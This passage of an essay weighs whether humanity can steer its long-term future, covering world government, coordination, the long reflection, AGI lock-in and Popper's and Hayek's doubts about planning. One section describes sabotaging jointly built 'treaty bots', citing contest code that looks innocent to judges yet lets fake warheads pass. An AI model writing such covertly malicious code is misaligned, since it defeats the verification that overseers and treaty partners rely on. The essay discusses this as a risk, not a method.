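The moral code can work without a ruler if enough people follow it. Suppose two followers gain 5 each from dealing with each other, two outsiders gain 3 each, a mixed pair gain 1 each, and each follower loses 2 by keeping the code. If a share f of people follow it, a follower gains 4f − 1 on average and an outsider gains 3 − 2f. People therefore do better by joining only when more than two-thirds have already joined. Above that share the code could spread to everyone, and below it the code shrinks.

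In Bostrom's view, all forms of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems. If that definition includes a world of separate states that keep a common code, then "steering needs a singleton" is nearly true by definition, and we would still not know whether steering needs a world state. It is more useful to ask whether some single body must be able to force everyone else to comply.

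In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add that a singleton need not steer at all. It might have no preferences about the long run, and could gradually lose its control.

### Why Bostrom expects one

Bostrom lists four problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war. A race to colonise space could use up resources that everyone might have shared, as the economist Robin Hanson predicts in a model of such a race. One group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm the rest of humanity or take most of the resources. And evolution might turn humanity's descendants into something nobody wanted.

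Bostrom argued in an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that selection favours whoever puts the most effort into multiplying, so beings that also spend time on play, art or friendship could gradually disappear. Suppose two populations start out equal, but one grows by 5% a year and the other by 4.5% because it keeps a tenth of its surplus for things it enjoys. The first would be 1.6 times as large after a century and about 118 times as large after a thousand years.

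In "The Future of Human Evolution", Nick Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes what selection rewards. A tax on the faster-growing population could pay for the slower one's growth until both grew at the same rate. But if only one country imposed the tax, it would slow its own fast growers and not those elsewhere, so the policy has to reach everyone who competes. A singleton could do that, but so could a group of states strong enough to keep outsiders from overtaking them.

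Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Over history, the top level of human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could continue this trend, though cryptography might make centralised control harder. A catastrophe could also speed it up, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations were created in response to world wars.

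Assadi describes a similar trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a thousandth of that time. The trend may also depend on rivalry. Larger states often grew by defeating or absorbing smaller ones, and a state with no rivals wouldn't face that pressure to stay together.

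### Three ways out, and what AI would do for each

AI would affect Assadi's three ways to escape competitive pressure differently.

He uses "world government" to mean roughly what the sociologist Max Weber meant by a state, a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force, but over all of human civilisation. No existing global body has such a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons, but can't compel the country to stop. A world government might form if governments voluntarily handed over more power, or if one of them conquered the rest.

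AI bears most directly on conquest, because it could make one country's economy grow much faster than everyone else's. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country with 15% of world output, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. This seems too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's (from 1/99 to 15/85), and the same growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, or three times the output of all other countries together. But several countries might accelerate at once, and small nuclear powers can be hard to coerce. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence.

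Advocates of multilateral coordination hope that AI will serve as the inspector and enforcer that states A and B lacked. Assadi calls jointly built enforcers "treaty bots" and warns that one side might secretly sabotage the shared design. His example is the Underhanded C Contest, which asks programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert judges but does something malicious. The 2015 task, on nuclear disarmament, was to write a program that compared measurements of an object with those of a trusted reference and reported only whether the object was a warhead. The winning entry changed how much of the data the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass, which could have let a state dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons.

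Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this trick, though the two sides could still have misunderstood what their software was supposed to do. Neural networks are harder to check. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by showing each other their code, but Assadi doubts that a neural network could read its own code much better than we can read our own brains.

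A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. AI might protect a modern community by finding weaknesses in its defences before an attacker does, but attackers can use AI to find them too. A defensive technology can even help a conqueror if only one side has it. Assadi's example is a reliable shield against nuclear missiles, whose sole owner could threaten everyone else.

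### A lower bound on an unchosen future

Assadi combines the three in a formula. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all of them are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all of them will be missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

He gives no estimates of his own. If the values were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for example, their product would be 0.336, so the chance of an unchosen future would be at least 33.6%.

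Each later probability must assume that the earlier remedies have failed. Distrust that prevents a world government would also make a strong treaty less likely, so someone who thinks coordination has an even chance of failing in general might put the chance of failure at 0.7 for worlds without a government. Assadi also adjusts for the possibility that humanity goes extinct, or loses control to AI systems, before any of this matters. If that chance is 10%, the bound falls to about 30%.

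The formula is most useful as a check on confidence. To get the bound below 5% with three equal values, you would need to give each remedy about a 63% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had failed. Being 95% sure of a lasting world government would also be enough.

The weak point is the assumption that competition without any of the three remedies must lead to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. It might lead to one people would have picked anyway, as the spread of farming may have done. So the 34% is better read as the minimum chance that nobody will be able to choose the outcome, good or bad.

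### The fishers of Alanya

The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or enforces private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users often find other solutions. One of her cases was the fishery at Alanya on Turkey's southern coast. The SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, describes how a growing number of net fishers came into conflict from 1960 onwards because they crowded the best sites and placed their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. They took about 15 years to solve the problem.

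As Assadi recounts, the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered sites, far enough apart not to interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting site and moved one site along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. The collection's record lists about 100 registered users and 45 small boats between 1976 and 1978. The collection links this record to Berkes (1986), in *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem*.

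Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why fishers would obey such a lottery. Suppose a boat alone at a good site catches 10 and a boat alone at a poor site catches 4. Two boats at the good site catch 3 each, and two at the poor site catch 2 each. A boat sent to the poor site catches 4 if it stays but only 3 if it joins the other boat. Neither boat gains by cheating, and over time each averages 7. Without the lottery, if each skipper chose a site at random, using odds that neither could improve on alone, both would end up at the good site about 79% of the time and average less than 4 each.

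This is a counterexample to the idea that only a ruler can prevent a ruinous competition. But the lottery works because an intruder spoils their own catch. State A expected 80 from fighting and only 60 from keeping its promise, so a lottery would not have held it back. The fishers also lived under a state that would have punished them for settling the matter by force, they could see one another's nets, and no boat was about to become ten times as powerful as the others. The number of parties is not a large difference, since there are only about twice as many national governments as there were registered users at Alanya.

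Ostrom (1999) reports that local groups all over the world have developed their own arrangements for managing shared resources, sometimes with help from outside authorities, but that other shared resources have continued to deteriorate. Acheson (2011) notes that Ostrom's examples of failure also included fisheries in Turkey. Alanya could withstand 15 years of conflict because its mistakes were reversible. If one country's lead in AI were growing quickly, the others might not have 15 years to find a rule.

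Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think many decision-makers could steer together, since they would only have to agree to head off forces that none of them wanted. For example, states might agree on how fast digital minds may copy themselves and leave everything else to each country.

They accept that steering without a central authority is harder, because people with different preferences have to act coherently and predict how they will affect one another. AI could help many people follow one complicated plan at the same time. They suggest that some of the best outcomes might come from a broad coalition that could steer before any single actor could seize control. They doubt that such a coalition is feasible now, but think it may become so. This is a judgement that has not been tested on a global scale.

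### A tyranny with no outside

The best-known argument against a world state is in the economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders were no longer willing to accept the misery their systems produced. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's reforms ran out of control. The misery itself had not threatened Communist rule, which was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

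Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because senior officials, more than anyone, could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it would learn little and fall behind until its neighbours could remove it. A totalitarian world state would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and it could stagnate without being overtaken.

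Even in a world of several states, officials may have nothing better to compare themselves with. In George Orwell's *1984*, three equally miserable empires share the world. On this argument, people are protected by having at least one freer country somewhere, which is more likely when there are more independent countries.

Caplan expects better surveillance to add little, because the danger to such regimes comes from doubters inside the ruling party, not from dissidents. He worries more about technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters or medicine that keeps a leader alive indefinitely. AGI could be another such technology. Assadi points out that AGI systems need not age or die, and that their owners might reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. He presents this as a way for humanity to preserve its values, but a dictator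 could also use it to preserve a regime.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* emphasises that such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

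The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by the policies of even a mild world government could not protect themselves by moving to another country.

Robert Wright, a journalist Caplan quotes, sees the trade more favorably. He asks whether you would rather give up sovereignty over your freezer, by letting international inspectors search it for anthrax, or over your life. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because the inspectors might one day come for other reasons.

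### Could a good singleton stay good?

Bostrom concedes much of this. He notes that when a state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better societies offer a model for reform. None of these safeguards would work against a bad singleton, which might last forever if its security technology were good enough.

He also replies that small states go bad too, and that a singleton could be as varied inside as a liberal democracy, with leaders its inhabitants elect. It needn't have the rigidity or the habit of expanding its own powers that people associate with large bureaucracies. A good one might deliberately keep different societies in different regions, so that some comparison between them would still be possible.

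These replies show that a good singleton is possible, but not how anyone could correct one that went wrong. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy, so its regions would be free only as long as it allowed. A bad singleton could abolish them, and the people living there would have no way to stop it. One proposed answer is to give global bodies expiry dates, but someone would still need the power to enforce them.

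Suppose that an effort to promote world government raised its chance from 0.4 to 0.5. With the other illustrative values unchanged, Assadi's bound would fall by 0.056, from 0.336 to 0.28. If one world government in ten became a lasting tyranny, the same effort would raise the chance of tyranny by 0.01. If the bound is taken as the actual probability of an unchosen future, the effort is worthwhile only if a lasting tyranny would be less than about 5.6 times as bad as an unchosen future. Someone who thinks that many unchosen futures would be decent places to live should probably reject the effort, especially since a tyranny would be a form of lock-in.

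Assadi urges caution for similar reasons and suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising to promote. A coalition of states keeps the outside comparison that Caplan values, and a member that dislikes the coalition's direction may be able to leave. But that member can then start competing again, so the coalition would have to discourage members from leaving without making it impossible.

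## Should humanity reflect before it commits itself?

A coalition of states that could steer would still have to decide where to go. People disagree about many of the questions that would matter most, such as how many people there should be and whether digital minds count morally. The long reflection is a proposal to postpone the largest decisions until humanity has thought about them properly. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases:

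1. Humanity reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or another permanent disaster is low and stays low.
2. It reflects on what it truly wants.
3. It acts on the answer and achieves its potential.

Safety comes first because, as *What is existential security* points out, even a very low yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough time. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. For a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 195,000.

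The length of the reflection therefore matters, and proposals vary widely. Ord suggests centuries or more. A research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. The philosopher William MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

Ord wants people to be confident enough about the broad shape of their goal before they take each bold and possibly irreversible step, such as settling other star systems, improving human biology through genetics, or letting people adopt very different biological forms. He doesn't expect the reflection to answer every moral question.

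### What would have to wait

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists ways to keep options open and presents them as ideas that nobody has examined in depth.

Several proposals for giving humanity time to reflect concern space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all others without a war. MacAskill would delay such projects by treaty, or at least allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. The limits could take effect automatically, for instance when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. He would also try to slow a very rapid acceleration in AI and prevent any autocracy from becoming dominant.

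William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a form of reflection he calls a "morally exploratory world", in which many societies live by different values. People could move between them, and he hopes their choices would let the best societies win out over time. But one society could end the experiment by conquering the rest, so some rules would have to be very hard to change. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in a few institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

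### Why AI could make a choice permanent

Many rulers have wanted their values to last forever. According to Assadi, values change anyway because writing them down loses information, and because people die and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them. He thinks AGI could remove both obstacles.

Digital systems can correct copying errors. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals and regularly compares them, replacing any digit that differs from the other two. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing between checks, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. Five copies would reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about one in 100 quadrillion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and an attack or software fault that affects all of them would defeat this protection. However, an AGI could notice and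 respond to physical threats to its computers.

AGI systems don't die, and their owners can reset them if their goals drift. They could therefore preserve a dictatorship without a new generation having to take over, and they could preserve any other values in the same way.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that it would be technically feasible for institutions built on AGI to competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It makes a fuller argument than Holden Karnofsky's earlier case for lock-in, which he called "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* because it had only some informal notes by Riedel behind it, not an in-depth technical report.

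Even so, perfect storage doesn't settle what a goal means in a new situation. A rule to protect all people might survive unchanged for a million years, but somebody would still have to decide whether it covers digital minds. A preserved AI could give the answer its makers would have given, if they had views that bear on the question. Resetting a system also requires someone who notices the drift and wants to undo it. A regime with perfectly stable values could still lose to a stronger rival, so permanent lock-in requires both technology that preserves its values and power that nobody can overtake.

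### How AI could help or distort the thinking

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how very capable AI advisers could help resolve moral disagreements that are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an adviser could help them find out who is right. Advisers could also point out errors that people would recognise once they saw them, and introduce arguments no human had thought of.

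Each person might run billions of simulations of themselves, each thinking for millions of years. MacAskill therefore says in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that the reflection might not take many calendar years. A short reflection would make the safety requirement much easier to meet. If it took 50 years, humanity would have a 95% chance of getting through it even at a risk of 0.1% a year.

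People would still have to want the advice. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would do something similar with AI, or would find their more reflective selves alien. For example, you might suspect that endless reflection would convince you that your partner matters no more than a stranger, but you might still buy your partner a birthday present.

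AI could also bias the result. Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI systems about politics, therapy and how to treat others, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, so the character that companies give these systems could shape the values people bring to their reflection. In the experiment with AI trustees, several models moved towards their own default answers when voting for a person's long-term good. If everyone used advisers with the same defaults, their views might converge, and the agreement would look like a moral discovery. To check for this, different groups could build advisers in different ways and see whether the people who use them reach similar conclusions.

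*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so even AI that sincerely helps people think may not be enough. On this view, people would first need a long process of fixing these flaws, and that process might fail.

### Letting a machine do the reflecting

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. In his example, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%.

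This would avoid centuries of waiting, but nobody would have gone through the reasoning. The driver whose delegate changed its position on the bus lane had the same problem, and here it would affect everyone alive.

The method also depends on choices about how to extrapolate. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that anyone idealising a person's values has to decide how to resolve contradictions, how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive and how far the result may move from where the person started. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the designers would make these choices first. He hoped that people's extrapolated wishes could then revise the method itself, though the first version would influence those revisions. He later wrote that the scheme was too complicated for the first powerful AI.

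### Would reflection freeze the world?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in his blog post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that the proposal would need a world government. He argues that many small choices pushing in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal.

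Ord has a partial answer. He rejects the idea of the world as one big country, because it could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He prefers the fewest binding rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also wants to postpone only steps that could lock in much of the future. Many irreversible changes don't do that. For example, a country that rebuilds its cities around cars can't easily go back, but it can still change them in other ways.

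Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But if competition continued everywhere else, it could reshape people's values during the reflection, and those who finally chose might want things that nobody would have wanted at the start. Preventing this would require controlling competition itself, which would move Ord's minimal rules closer to the world government Hanson describes.

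Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that a long reflection would require many people to give up short-term gains, so authoritarian institutions would have to restrain them. He also doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

MacAskill's exploratory world answers the second point better than the first, since people would learn from how different societies turned out. They could also keep curing diseases and getting richer while they reflected. But people moving between societies would reveal only what suits those who can move. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that past moral progress often came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. Digital minds might not do so either, if their makers designed them never to complain.

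*Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a further objection, that safety and reflection can't be separate stages. To become safe, humanity might have to create a powerful global authority or permanent surveillance, but the reflection is supposed to examine such choices before anyone makes them. The lock-in paradox also implies this. A defender can reply that some early commitments are much easier to undo than others, and that people could choose the safest reversible option.

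### Would reflecting people agree?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even under good conditions. People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, differences between people's goals start to matter. Someone who values only pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would seem a waste to someone who values satisfying many different desires.

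Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have just left the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by 10 degrees are less than two metres apart after 10 metres, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

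They then consider two possibilities. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, it may be so strange that people learn it and don't care, or avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, people reflect from different starting points and by different methods, so they may not reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently.

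How much this matters depends on whether only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, as an earlier essay in the same series assumes. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one, much less agreement is needed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection may still be useful, because people who disagree can trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. So reflection could be worthwhile without producing a single answer, if it helped each group find out what it would accept. Groups with similar values may gain less from trading. For example, two believers who want the universe devoted to different gods have less to offer each other than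 either has to offer an environmentalist.

Threats could spoil such bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Bob may then be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

Reflecting first could also make a bargain harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many people now have wants that take few resources to satisfy, so an early bargain could give them most of what they care about. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be for ever more resources, and reflection with AI might push more people towards such views. The range of bargains everyone would accept could therefore shrink while people reflect. But an early bargain would bind people before they understood what they were giving up, which the long reflection is meant to avoid.

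### Aiming for a good intermediate state

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he sets out in the essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 7 January 2026). A viatopia is a stage at which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He contrasts aiming for a viatopia with designing a perfect society in advance, and with the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to solve the most urgent problems one at a time.

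A note to the newsletter version of the essay defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. That outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile in a ranking of every way history could go, judged from today.

If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of ending up at 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies as a viatopia. If the 40% were instead a 30% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of a terrible future worth −100, the expected value would fall to 44 and the society would not qualify. Nor would a society certain to stay comfortable at 40. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10% of what it could be, so by his estimate the present world is far from viatopia.

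Applying this test requires knowing what is valuable, which the reflection is supposed to find out. MacAskill therefore also lists things that would help a society whatever it wanted, such as scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions for steering well, including open options, decision-making in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Open options and stability are in tension, as in the lock-in paradox. He calls the list provisional and leaves a concrete description for later essays.

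### Who decides when the reflection is over?

Hanson points out that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block that decision, and the reflection might continue forever. Stocker asks why people who had managed to run a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A modern example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later.

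Expiry works less well for a reflection meant to last a long time. If the reflection had to be renewed by vote every 20 years, and each vote had a 5% chance of failing, it would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would probably end because of one bad vote rather than because anyone had found an answer. Stopping too early is also harder to correct than continuing too long, since voters can end the reflection 20 years later, but ending it may set off something that nobody can undo.

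Ord's version partly avoids this problem, because people would judge each irreversible step separately and no one would have to declare the whole reflection finished. But someone would still have to judge each step. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who could look at what the machine was about to do and veto it but not change it. Humanity has no assembly that could give a binding answer on a decision such as settling other stars, and a state or company able to send the ships could go without asking.

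## Can anyone steer a civilisation?

Even if humanity had an assembly that could rule on settling other stars, its members would still need to know what each choice would lead to, perhaps over thousands of years. Assadi discusses this problem only in a footnote, where he writes that whether humanity could ever know enough is "very much open to doubt".

The classic reasons for doubt come from the philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both wrote in the 1940s against the idea that experts could direct a whole society. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and Hayek that nobody can gather the knowledge needed to run a society from its centre. Both also considered whether computers would change this.

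### Popper's argument

Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that let us forecast its general course. Marx, for example, thought that capitalism would inevitably give way to communism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the short version of Popper's reply, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

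1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theories in physics do.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper argues that if we already knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we couldn't discover it tomorrow. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon face mass starvation but couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

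Step 3 goes further than the first two steps support, because knowledge influences history but doesn't determine all of it. Nobody in 1950 could have described a smartphone, but a demographer could have reasonably estimated how many people would be over 70 in 2020, since all of them had already been born.

Popper wrote that his argument against predicting history applies only to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes this as the difference between "if you want A, do B" and "A will happen". Steering needs the first kind, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out.

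It does make steering over long periods much harder. McDonough thinks an economist might predict the effect of a specific stimulus over the next few years, but not over ten, and certainly not over fifty. If each decade has a 20% chance of bringing a discovery that upsets the assumptions behind a plan, the chance that those assumptions still hold after a century is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

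### Would a better predictor escape it?

An AI system that did research much faster than people do could predict many human discoveries, because it would have made them first. Popper's answer was that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He claimed to have proved this, in a passage quoted in Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, and later published the proof in *The Open Universe* (1982).

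The basic idea can be understood without the proof. Suppose a machine will finish a long calculation in December. If it could report the answer in January, it would already have the answer then. A quicker method might produce the answer by January, but then that method would have made the discovery.

In Samizdata's *Historicism and science* (2009), a blogger imagines AI systems that have spent decades studying records of civilisations across the galaxy. They could forecast the history of less advanced civilisations and test those forecasts, but they couldn't forecast their own history unless an older civilisation was willing to tell them about it.

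An AI that watched humanity in secret might predict a great deal. But if an AI helps humanity steer, its discoveries and advice become part of the history it is trying to predict. Marx had a similar problem. McDonough points out that by publishing his account of how capitalism would collapse, Marx gave capitalists the chance to prevent it.

A forecast can sometimes allow for its own effects. Suppose a road will have a 30-minute delay if a traffic app announces nothing, and each minute of delay the app announces diverts enough drivers to cut the real delay by half a minute. If the app announces 30 minutes, the delay will be only 15. If it announces 20, the delay will be 20 and the forecast will be right. But no announcement would be right if the drivers were determined to prove the app wrong, as political opponents often are with forecasts.

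AI could also shorten the period over which anyone can plan. If it compressed ten years of discoveries into one, the 20% risk per decade would become a 20% risk per year. The plan that had an 11% chance of lasting a century would have the same chance of lasting ten years.

One response is to choose plans that depend less on the forecast. Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019), in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, recommend decisions that turn out acceptably in many possible futures over the best decision for one expected future. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while plan B is worth 60 if it is right and 50 if it is wrong. Someone who thinks the forecast has a 65% chance of being right would expect 65 from A and 56.5 from B, and so prefer A. If the true chance is only 50%, B is better, with an expected value of 55 compared with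 50 for A.

B is therefore the safer choice for anyone unsure how good the forecast is. Parson and colleagues add that the method also suits people who disagree about goals, since they can look for a plan that everyone finds acceptable. They call this hopeful speculation, because nobody had yet built the method into AI systems. The method also assumes that people can list the futures to check, but they can't list discoveries nobody has thought of.

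### Blueprints and repairs

Popper wanted people to change society on purpose. He wrote, "Instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate," a line that Cornelissen (2014) places at the head of a chapter in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. Popper sided with what he called the social engineer, who believes that people can change human history "just as we have changed the face of the earth" (quoted in Ezeugwu, 2020).

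But Popper distinguished two kinds of social engineering. Utopian engineering tries to build a whole society from a blueprint, while piecemeal engineering designs, runs and repairs particular institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that large-scale planning from a blueprint would inevitably end in disaster, because human actions have consequences that nobody can foresee. In a free society, citizens can criticise a policy, and the government can drop it if it fails, as scientists drop a theory that fails a test.

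Piecemeal change also makes it easier to learn what works. Suppose a city changes its bus fares, school hours and parking charges in the same month, and traffic falls by 10%. The new fares might have cut traffic by 15% while the new school hours added 5%, but the city can't tell. If it made one change at a time, it would probably find out what each one did. A planner who rebuilds a whole society at once faces the same problem with thousands of changes.

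Piecemeal repair is a limited way to steer a civilisation because it deals with harms people have already noticed. Farming spread through many small local changes, and foragers who disliked the result couldn't undo it. Parson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with new technology, known as the Collingridge paradox. Early on, people don't know enough to control a technology because its effects aren't yet visible. Later they know more but have less power over it, because many people depend on it or profit from it. Parson and colleagues regard this as a persistent tension, not as proof that control is impossible.

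Some decisions also can't be split into small steps. A nuclear disarmament treaty that only two-thirds of states joined might be worse than no treaty if the remaining third kept their weapons. A world authority that went wrong might be strong enough to stop anyone from fixing it.

### What a price tells people

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about knowledge that people already have, rather than the future knowledge that concerned Popper. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everybody's preferences, Hayek wrote, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic. But each person has only a small part of this knowledge, and some of the parts contradict one another.

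Hayek was thinking mainly of what people know about their own time and place, rather than of scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Such facts change from day to day. They also get lost in statistics, because a statistician has to group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

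However, the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek thought that prices tell him most of what he needs, and he used tin as his example. Suppose that mines sell 100 tonnes a month at $20,000 a tonne to three manufacturers:

| User | Tonnes per month | Price above which the user switches to a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics maker | 40 | $50,000 |
| Can maker | 40 | $30,000 |
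| Toy maker | 20 | $22,000 |

A mine floods, and only 80 tonnes are left. At $20,000 the three firms still want 100 tonnes, so they bid the price up. When it passes $22,000, the toy maker switches to plastic, and the other two want exactly the 80 tonnes available. The toy maker has given up the tin that was easiest to replace, without needing to know about the flood.

An official who knew only that supply had fallen by a fifth might cut everyone's ration by a fifth. If each firm values a tonne at its switching price, these cuts would cost 8 × $50,000 + 8 × $30,000 + 4 × $22,000, or $728,000. The toy maker's switch costs 20 × $22,000, or $440,000.

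The official could have done as well as the market with the figures in the last column. But if the official asks for them, each firm has a reason to exaggerate, like the homeowner in Krier's bargaining club. Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, had emphasised that planned economies lack incentives. As Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains, Hayek went further and argued that planners would lack the information they need even if they solved the problem of incentives. For example, the toy maker's figure might depend on what a plastics supplier offered that morning.

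Hayek's example shows that thousands of people can adjust to one another without anyone in charge, but it doesn't show that they will like the result. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers want, and rich people's wants count for more. If the mine pollutes a river, the price of tin leaves out the harm to people downstream. It also leaves out the interests of anyone born in 2200. Factory farming comes from the same process. In 1945 Hayek claimed only that nobody had yet designed a system that kept the valuable features of the market, particularly people's freedom to choose what to do with their knowledge and skill.

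### Orders that nobody designed

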